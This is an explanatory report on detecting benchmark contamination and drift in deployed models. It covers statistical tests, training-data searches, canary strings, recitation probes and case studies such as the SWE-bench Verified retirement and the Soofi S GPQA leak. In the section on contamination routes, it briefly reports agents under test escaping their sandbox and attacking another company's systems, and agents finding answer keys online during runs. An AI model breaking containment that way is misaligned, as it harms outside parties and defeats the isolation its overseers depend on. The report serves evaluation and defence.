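# Detecting Benchmark Contamination and Drift in Deployed AI Models

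## Benchmark scores, contamination and drift

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, developers and customers use to compare AI models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and traces the deep-learning boom to a 2012 result on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet.

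A benchmark score can mislead even when the questions are good. Contamination is the error that results when a model has been exposed to the test, or something close to it, before being evaluated. Drift occurs when the company that serves a model changes it but keeps its name, so a score from spring may no longer describe the model customers use in autumn. Either may produce a difference of only a few points between two scores, and many other things cause differences of that size.

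### How a score arises

One example of a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that the AI developer OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem, or item, consists of a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code before the fix. The model changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some tests check that the change fixes the bug, and others check that it doesn't break anything else. The model solves an item only if every test passes, and its score is the share of items it solves.

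That percentage depends on the model, the items, the harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run the benchmark), the grader (here the test program, elsewhere a person or another model) and chance. Chance matters because a language model usually draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates, so it may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next.

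Sometimes a test run leaves out part of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solves 380 of 477 problems scores 79.7%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 76.0% to 80.6%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would have solved.

A model's benchmark score can also depend on the set-up used to run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents (models that work through many steps with tools), differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. The leading models on such tests often differ by less than that.

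Benchmark graders sometimes reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Software engineers found material faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of them. In one item, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. About 82 items, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved only the remaining items would score about 84%.

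Benchmark scores can also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified items from three models in two harnesses for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The spread persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely token.

### Contamination, exposure and drift

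Contamination occurs when information about a test raises a model's score independently of the ability being tested. One SWE-bench Verified item, based on the Django software, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter was introduced around Django version 4.1, so it recalled from the release a detail that the problem statement left out.

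Exposure is a weaker notion, meaning that an item, or a version of it, was in the training data, whether or not this changed the score. A model may retain nothing from a question that appeared once among trillions of words, or it may have been able to solve the question anyway. Not everyone distinguishes exposure from contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls a model contaminated if its training data contain exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, or items from the same underlying distribution, and treats a higher score as a frequent consequence. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, say instead that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets the system reach the score without the claimed capability. Reciting a test question shows that a model was exposed to it, but this narrower definition also requires evidence that the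 exposure raised its score.

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed model behaves while its name stays the same. Suppose a firm uses a model through a provider's API to sort customer complaints. In March the model sorts 90 of 100 test complaints correctly. In June, with the same complaints, prompts and model name, it sorts 78 correctly. If neither chance nor a fault in the firm's setup explains the fall, the model has drifted.

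Drift here means a change in the served model while the inputs stay fixed, which is why tests for it send the same items repeatedly. In older machine-learning usage, the word often refers to changes in the data instead. For example, a bank trains a fraud detector on one year's purchases, customers start to shop differently, and the detector becomes less accurate although nobody has changed it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, call this kind of shift "data drift".

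### Five routes into a score

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination by the safeguard that fails to stop it. They ask whether the information reached the model in training or during the test and, if in training, what it was about. They order the routes so that each one survives at least the characteristic remedy for the one before it. The training cutoff in the table is the date after which no text entered a model's training data.

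| Route | Example | Safeguard it survives | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: the item itself | A web crawl picks up a public test with its answers | None; it heads the order | Keeping items private; removing copies from training data |
| Derivative: the source documents | A private genetics test draws on case reports that anyone can read online | Keeping items private | Tracking sources; items that require combining several of them |
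| Temporal: the later outcome | An item asks for a prediction of which gene causes a disease, and the discovery predates the training cutoff | Tracking sources, since these predate the discovery | Items on matters still open at the cutoff |
| Distributional: the general pattern | New word problems follow a familiar template | Writing new items after the cutoff | Altering items without changing the skill they need; generating fresh ones |
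| Acquired: answers obtained during the run | An agent finds the fix in a project's version history, or the answer key on the web | Every safeguard on training data | Isolation, a cleaned environment, review of transcripts |

Keeping a test private, the obvious remedy, therefore blocks only the direct route. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, exact and same-meaning copies belong to the direct route, and the shared-distribution case belongs to the distributional route. A tester using that paper's definition would have no category for the other three routes.

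A paraphrase or translation of a benchmark item still counts as direct contamination, even though a filter that looks for shared strings of words will miss it. Contamination is direct if withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. SWE-bench is hard to classify by this test. Its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed, so withholding the benchmark would not have kept them out of training, but each fix is also the answer to a benchmark item.

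Cursor, which makes a coding tool, offers a plausible recent example of the derivative route. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company builds its internal test, CursorBench, from its engineers' own sessions. Many tasks come from its internal codebase, which lowers the risk that models have seen them. However, a snapshot of that codebase was later included by accident in the training data for Grok 4.5, a model Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses this, says that it gave the model an advantage of unclear size, and leaves CursorBench out of the published results. Cursor does not use the term "derivative", but the case broadly fits because the benchmark's source material entered the training data.

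Temporal contamination may involve no shared text. The question can be new, but the model recalls a fact when the test was meant to measure forecasting. Distributional contamination is even harder to identify because it changes what a score measures without obviously inflating it. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold for it. They ask testers to fix a set of harmless alterations before scoring, such as new names and numbers, and to report scores on the original and altered items side by side. They treat a drop larger than chance would explain as evidence, but not proof.

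Acquired contamination occurs during a particular run, so a benchmark's maker cannot guarantee that other people's runs are free of it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, leak into papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites, which a model can then find while searching during the test. Cursor measured the effect on another test, SWE-bench Multilingual, by hiding each project's history and blocking nearly all network access. The gap between scores on the standard and stricter harnesses was under 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.5 points for Cursor's Composer 2.5 and 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max. These gaps are a proxy for contamination, since blocking network access may also remove legitimate help. Still, scores on this public test appear nearly sound for Opus 4.6 but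 badly inflated for the later Opus 4.8 Max.

Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and attacked another company's systems. By OpenAI's account, most of them had already derived the correct answers without breaking in, using a method that anyone could recover from the benchmark's published code. Angulo and colleagues take the incident as proof that containment can fail, but not as evidence of how often it does. They exclude tampering with the grader from their five acquisition routes because it gives the model no information about the answer and calls for a different remedy. They do not claim that the list covers every future failure, but no document in their audit of published reports addressed all five routes.

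### The statistics of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. For items marked right or wrong, with a proportion p correct out of n items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that gets 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula assumes that items are independent, so it understates the standard error when several questions are about the same passage of text. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

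If an endpoint scores 80% in March and 76% in June on the same 500 items, the null hypothesis is that the model has not changed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the difference and a p-value of about 0.13, which is weak evidence that the model changed.

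But both runs used the same items, and some are hard for the model in any month. Miller recommends analyzing the difference in score on each item, which removes the noise the two runs share. If the March and June item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points and the p-value to 0.03, making the four-point difference significant at the usual 5% threshold.

A false positive is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. With a 5% threshold, this happens in about one in twenty tests of an unchanged model, so someone who checks a stable endpoint daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Power is the chance that a test detects a real effect. The paired comparison above would detect a true four-point fall only about 58% of the time, so a negative result is weak evidence that the score hasn't fallen. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference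 80% of the time, at a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 969 items under favourable assumptions. Asking each question several times also increases power. In another of his examples, with 198 items, collecting ten answers per item instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A permutation test gives a p-value without a formula for the standard error. For each item, the tester tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "March" and "June" on its two marks, then recomputes the difference in scores across all items. The tester does this 999 times. If the model has not changed, the labels are arbitrary and the real difference should look like one of the shuffled ones. If 9 of the 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01.

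Contamination detectors usually give each item or model a suspicion score rather than a verdict. Researchers grade them by AUROC, the chance that a random contaminated case scores above a random clean one. Suppose three items that were in the training data score 9, 7 and 4, and two that were not score 5 and 3. The contaminated item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing would give 50%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms at the cut-off a tester uses, so AUROC alone does not show whether the detector is reliable enough to support a claim that a particular model is contaminated.

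### Why the checks need repeating

Each new training run draws on newer text, which may include a test that was absent from the last crawl, so a finding that one model is uncontaminated does not carry over to its successor. In an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out that since models began to train on the web, evaluators neither know nor control what data a model was trained on.

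Public tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores eighteen months after releasing the benchmark, after finding that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the fixes or problem texts. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Cursor updates its private test every few months, mainly to keep up with how developers use agents.

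Providers decide when live services change, so a single test on the day of purchase may not show how an endpoint will behave later. Rao and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that models tested before release also need repeated testing afterwards, partly because a model can behave differently on identical input. Participants in the institute's workshops also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases.

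## Finding test questions in training data and in what models can recite

The most direct evidence that a model was exposed to a benchmark is the benchmark's own text, found in the training data or in the model's output. Anyone with the training data can search it for the benchmark's items. Few developers publish that data, so outsiders usually have to trust the developer's own search or try to make the model write out an item that the prompt does not contain.

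### Matching word sequences

The simplest search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. An invented test item might read, "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many rolls are left?" It has 18 words and so contains 14 runs of five words, beginning with "A baker fills 3 trays" and "baker fills 3 trays with". The searcher lists each item's runs and counts how many occur in each training document. A web page that includes the whole baker item contains all 14.

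Suppose another page contains the question "Three racks hold a dozen buns apiece. After customers buy 20, what number remains?" The arithmetic and the answer, 16, are the same as in the test item, but the two texts do not share even two consecutive words. The search therefore misses this page, even though a model trained on it has practised the test item.

Short runs of words match by accident, because thousands of exercises contain "how many are left". Long runs can miss a copy in which one word has changed. If a copy of the baker item has "eats" instead of "sells", nine of the item's 14 five-word runs still match. OpenAI used 13-word runs for GPT-3. The item has only six runs of that length, and all six include the changed word, so none match.

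Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe a current version of this search, which the carmaker Xpeng ran on the training data of a small language model. They index the five-word runs in benchmark questions and use the index to pull out training documents that overlap with them. Rare runs count for more than common ones. The usual weight for a run is log(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the run. Among a million documents, a run found in only one gets a weight of 13.8, and a run found in 10,000 gets 4.6. For each candidate document they then compute

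score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap.

They call an item contaminated if the score is at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone is at least 0.5, and they settle borderline cases with rules for each benchmark and by hand. A page with the baker question and its answer would score 1. A page that copied the question word for word but left out the answer would score 0.75, just under the threshold, so the borderline rules would determine whether the item counts as contaminated. The search retrieves documents by their overlap with the question, so it would miss the page about buns, and nobody would compare that page's answer.

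*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, also treats an item's question, answer and passage separately. Its tool can flag an item on the question alone if the question is informative and the match is strong. A matching answer adds support, mostly where the question is short or someone has edited it. A matching passage is weak evidence by itself, since reading tests often take their passages from reference documents.

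Some tools can match text despite small edits. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search that allows for substituted, inserted and deleted words. It lists 36 benchmark examples that only this looser search flagged, including a sentence on how direct current differs from alternating current, and gives the result of a manual check for each. Such a search would catch the example in which the baker "eats" rolls, but probably not the one with buns.

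Developers can remove the matching documents before training or rescore the model afterwards without the matching items. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) took the second approach. It found that removing the matching items raised scores about as often as it lowered them, and concluded that contamination had little effect on the results overall. Some of these comparisons used very few questions. On the free-response part of the AP US History exam, four of the five questions overlapped with training data, so the "non-contaminated" score of 100% came from a single question.

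Yang and colleagues at Xpeng made the same comparison on eight benchmarks. Without the flagged items, the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 78.6 to 76.9. The score on MBPP, a set of beginners' programming tasks, rose from 45.0 to 47.3, and the other six scores moved by a point or less. The researchers infer that contamination had a limited effect. But the GSM8K result implies a fair amount of overlap, because even if the model got every flagged item right, at least 7% of the items must have been flagged to move the average that far. In general, the comparison is also weakened because the flagged items may be easier or harder than the rest, and the "clean" items may include some that the model saw in training with different wording.

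### Canary strings

A canary string is a marker that a benchmark's maker puts in the test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. The maker generates a random identifier, for example 32 hexadecimal characters, and adds it to every file with a request not to train on the contents. A developer who honours the request searches the training data for the string and drops every document that contains it, without needing to know anything about the test. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible 32-character strings, so an accidental match is very unlikely.

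The string can also serve as a probe. A model that completes the identifier from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. That document might be the test file or a web page that discusses the canary.

This protection works only if the marker is copied along with the questions and developers run the filter. A forum post that quotes one question without the file's header carries no marker, and neither does a paraphrase or a translation. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended adhering strictly to canary strings and password-protecting published tests. Neither measure would have kept that benchmark's answers out of training data, because the bug fixes were already public.

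### Matching meaning

To find the page about buns, a searcher needs a measure of similarity that does not depend on shared words. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The lists are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96, for the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

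The baker and the buns would probably get a high similarity score, but so would many bakery exercises that call for a different calculation. Similarity therefore only supplies candidates, and someone has to read them. Yang and colleagues at Xpeng keep pairs with a similarity above 0.8, have a language model judge them, and then have people inspect them. They count a pair only if the two texts have the same meaning and test the same thing.

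They ran this search only on the examples used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, they relied on matching five-word runs. Both searches would have missed a reworded test question on an ordinary web page. They may have limited the first search because embedding a text takes far more computation than looking up its word sequences.

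### Reworded items in an open training set

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang, Lianmin Zheng and others found reworded test items in widely used training sets and showed that standard filters miss them. When they fine-tuned models on reworded items, scores rose on the originals. They did not examine whether scores also rose on the benchmark's other items.

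In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists. A document in Olmo 3's training data does the same job with a function that calls itself on each inner list, and the two programs have almost no text in common.

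They embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each benchmark item, they took up to 100 passages per dataset from the most similar 0.1%. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each passage was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the pairs Flash flagged. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items from CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. About 60–85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, so relying on similarity scores alone would often produce false matches even in that range.

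The researchers regard these shares as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. However, that judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a human-labelled sample. At that rate, an item compared with 100 non-duplicate passages would almost always have at least one false match, so the lower-bound claim depends heavily on the second judge.

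The definition of a duplicate is also broad. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain. A model that learned it from ordinary code has acquired the ability the item tests, which is not contamination in the sense used here. The 100% figure for MBPP may reflect how common its tasks are as much as leaks from the benchmark.

The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found:

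| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: any shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared runs of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages may somewhat understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already cleaned its data, possibly removing the duplicates that are easiest to catch. But the result shows that a corpus can pass every standard filter and still contain many reworded test items.

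Cleaning can also miss exact copies. The same search found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's final training stage, reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. The model's ZebraLogic score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase, though reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning in general.

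### What the rewordings did to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on duplicates of some benchmark items also helps a model with the other items. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves, with a related benchmark as a control. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the reworded version of an item was a new story with the same clues. For MBPP, it was a paraphrased task with a different program as its solution.

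| Benchmark and duplicates | Before | After: duplicated half | After: other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
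| MBPP, reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on duplicates of half the MuSR items raised scores on the other half by about 20 points, and rewordings raised them as much as exact copies did. Training on passages that were merely similar to MuSR items had almost no effect, so matching the topic was not enough. This is the distributional route described earlier, in which the model learns the pattern of the test and then correctly answers items it has not seen.

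The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles had little effect, and one combination of alterations lowered the score by more than 8 points. Rewordings of MBPP raised the score on its control, the coding test HumanEval, by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

The word "shallow" in the paper's title means that the gains stay within the benchmark. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves, because it depends on the controls. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the control for MuSR, a set of detective puzzles, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not show up. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

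They also tested what they consider a realistic level of contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, 500 of which were rewordings of MuSR items, four for each item in one half of the set. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training.

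The dose is realistic for beginners' Python tasks, but Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to MuSR scores if its mysteries were as common in training data as those tasks, not that current scores are 10 points too high.

### Paraphrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

Soofi S is an open German–English model from a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Its training data included QA-base, a set the developers built from paraphrased practice questions for 25 benchmarks, in both languages. In July 2026, shortly after the model's release, outsiders who examined the published data found that it also contained paraphrases of the actual test questions of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, including its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond.

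*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) confirmed the finding and traced it to a mislabeled test set. Benchmarks often have separate parts for training and testing. GPQA has only a test set, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels a single part "train" by default. The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the test questions in the training data. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

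The developers had been watching benchmark scores during training and saw nothing wrong. Over the phase that included the contaminated data, the model's GPQA Diamond score climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4. This rise of 11.1 points did not stand out, because over the same phase the model's HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and its score on the science and mathematics part of the knowledge test MMLU rose by 9.0. The developers did not train a second model without the paraphrases, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the GPQA Diamond rise the paraphrases caused.

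They withdrew the GPQA scores, recomputed the averages of all the models they had compared, and published a corrected dataset. They now check each dataset against a list of parts approved for training, which addresses the cause. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but that would do little to prevent a repeat of this accident, because the questions were paraphrased and partly machine-translated.

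The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports the consortium's response. A project participant argued that the episode shows the value of openness, because outsiders could find the problem only in public data. That argument is sound, since a developer that made the same mistake with private data might never have noticed. Ellamind, one of the partner companies, also tested the model on its own private questions and said that the results held up. This is not an independent check, because Ellamind helped to build the model.

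### Asking a model to recite a test

When the training data are private, researchers can test only the model itself. Early probes gave the model the first part of a test question and asked for the rest. The Decoder reported one such test, in which researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models the first 60% of mathematics problems. They concluded that the models owed much of their high scores to memorization, and found that the scores dropped sharply on newly written problems.

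Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* that a completion prompt already contains part of the question, so a match can have other explanations. Given "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls", many people would continue with "How many rolls are left?" without having seen the item. A convincing probe has to draw out something that the prompt does not suggest.

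OpenAI built an automated probe of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. The probe used GPT-5 to question OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each item, GPT-5 received the ID, the problem description, the original human-written fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details of the item, and could adapt its approach to earlier answers. It could change the target's instructions, the question and the opening words of the target's reply.

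After every turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the item had appeared and graded the contamination on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so a second judge checked each strong case for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI's staff manually reviewed the strong examples they published.

In one example, a bug made Django, a toolkit for building websites, query its database during a login attempt even when the username was missing. GPT-5 gave the item's number and most of the sentence describing the problem. GPT-5.2 named the right file, class and method, and wrote the condition that the fix adds, `if username is None or password is None`. A good programmer might guess the username check, but nothing in the prompt mentioned passwords, so the password check is stronger evidence that the model had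 seen the fix.

Gemini 3 Flash needed less prompting. Given the item's number and a request for the exact text, it produced details of another Django problem and its fix, including a new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy package Astropy. This example is weaker evidence than the others because the fix deletes those lines. They were in Astropy's code before the fix, so a model could know them without having seen the fix or the benchmark.

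The fixes were public, so none of these transcripts can show that a model was trained on the benchmark's own files. This makes little difference to the score, because a model that has memorized a fix can reproduce it whichever source it came from.

OpenAI published a handful of transcripts but no count of strong cases for each model. The audit supports its claim that every model tested had seen some of the problems or fixes, but readers cannot tell whether a model had seen five items or 400, or which of the three had the largest advantage. OpenAI acknowledges that the three models also differ in ability, and it excluded models that reason at length before they answer.

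### Flawed tests and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The case against the benchmark rested on both the recitation probe and the finding, described earlier, that 59.4% of 138 difficult items had material faults. At least six engineers reviewed each item. In 35.5% of the items, the tests required a specific implementation detail that a correct fix didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults. One item from the mathematics package SymPy describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model that fixes only the described bug will fail.

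These faults would lower scores, while contamination raises them, partly by helping models pass the faulty items. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated function name or fix the two unmentioned bugs, and so can pass where an equally able model that hasn't memorized it can't. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. Some of those successes may have been good guesses, since a model can sometimes guess the name that the tests expect. Still, as scores approached the ceiling set by the faulty items, further progress increasingly required information that a model would not have unless it had seen the fixes.

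OpenAI stopped reporting the score for both reasons and recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probe had found some contamination there too, but it was much rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so the replacement also has a serious problem with task quality, but that estimate doesn't measure whether models have memorized the tasks.

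### How much a recited item proves

Qin and colleagues designed a probe in November 2026 that uses no hints. They gave base models, which have not been fine-tuned as assistants, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. A base model usually writes more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether any of these matched other items in the test, counting a match only if the question, all its options and the reference answer appeared together, word for word apart from capitals and spacing.

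Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's items with their reference solutions, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of GSM8K, often in the same order as the test file. It also reproduced a misspelling in HumanEval, "examble" for "example", as did Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Matches this long and exact are very unlikely to be coincidence, so the models were almost certainly exposed to the items they recited.

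Even a complete match can occur without a leak. The items of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, come in pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can produce the other without having seen it in training. All four models that the researchers tested reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little else. The researchers rightly do not count these matches as leaks.

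The share of test items a model recites is a poor estimate of the share it has seen. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions. ERNIE recited 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, although the questions are nearly the same, presumably because it had memorized the original solutions. How much a model recites also depends on the prompt. The researchers looked for signs that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro knew the hidden grading rules of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. While solving tasks normally, it stated rules it had not been given on 9 of 63 tasks. When they asked it to list its instructions and supplied the start of its reasoning, it stated such rules on 34 of 66. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since the older Kimi K3 also produced such rules on 6 of 66 tasks. Still, a tester who used only the first method would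 have reported far less exposure.

Recitation also doesn't show how many points a model has gained. Qin and colleagues propose an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every recited item as wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. But its HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66, which is not a credible measure of how well it programs, because it might have solved many of the recited problems without having seen them.

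The adjusted score is more useful as one end of a range. If the items that a model did not recite gave it no unearned points, its uncontaminated average lies somewhere between the two figures:

| Base model | Anti-Hack average | Original average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.48 | 77.95 |
| Hy3-preview | 78.55 | 79.86 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 75.03 | 80.01 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 68.55 | 85.17 |

ERNIE's range contains the other three models' ranges, so we can't tell from these data whether it is the best of the four or the worst. Narrowing the range would require training otherwise identical models with and without the test items to measure how much exposure adds to a score.

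A failure to recite a test item proves even less, because the model may refuse, the prompt may not suit it, or it may have learned from the item without storing its wording. Qin and colleagues warn that a result of zero does not establish that the training data were clean. The training data for Soofi S, for example, contained paraphrases of GPQA questions, so the model could have failed every request for the original wording and still have trained on the test's content.

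## Statistical signs that a model has seen a test

A model trained on a test item may still give its wording a higher probability than it otherwise would, even if it cannot recite the item. A tester can feed the model a text and read off the probability it gave each token. The log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 for a probability of 100%, about −0.7 for 50%, and about −4.6 for 1%.

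Pretraining raises the log probabilities (logprobs) a model assigns to its training text, so unusually high logprobs on a test can be a sign of exposure. Anyone can compute them for a model with published weights. For a closed model, testers depend on what the provider's endpoint returns, which may be only text. These methods test for exposure but don't measure how many points it added to a score. *ConStat* (2024) tries to estimate that number from scores on other versions of the questions.

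### Loss and Min-K%

The simplest score is the loss, which is the negative average log probability of a text's tokens. A tester picks a threshold and flags every item with a loss below it. But plain, predictable sentences have a low loss whether or not the model has trained on them.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that leaves out the easy tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens that the model rates as very unlikely, and that training on the text makes such tokens rarer. Their Min-K% score is the mean logprob of the least likely k% of tokens:

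Min-K% = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it),

where the sum runs over the E tokens with the lowest probabilities. A score closer to zero is more suspicious. In a small trial, k = 20 worked best, and they kept that value.

Suppose a model gives eight of the ten tokens in a test item a probability of 50%, and gives the other two, a name and an unusual number, 1% and 2%. The loss is 1.41. The Min-20% score uses only the name and the number, and is −4.26. If training raised their probabilities to 20% and 25%, the loss would fall to 0.85 and the Min-20% score would rise to −1.50. The change in the Min-20% score is five times as large as the change in loss because the score leaves out the eight easier tokens, whose probabilities stayed the same.

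To test Min-K%, Shi and colleagues collected 394 old Wikipedia pages about events, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 pages created from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have trained on. Across five models, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 72%, compared with 67% for the loss. Detection was easier with longer texts and larger models.

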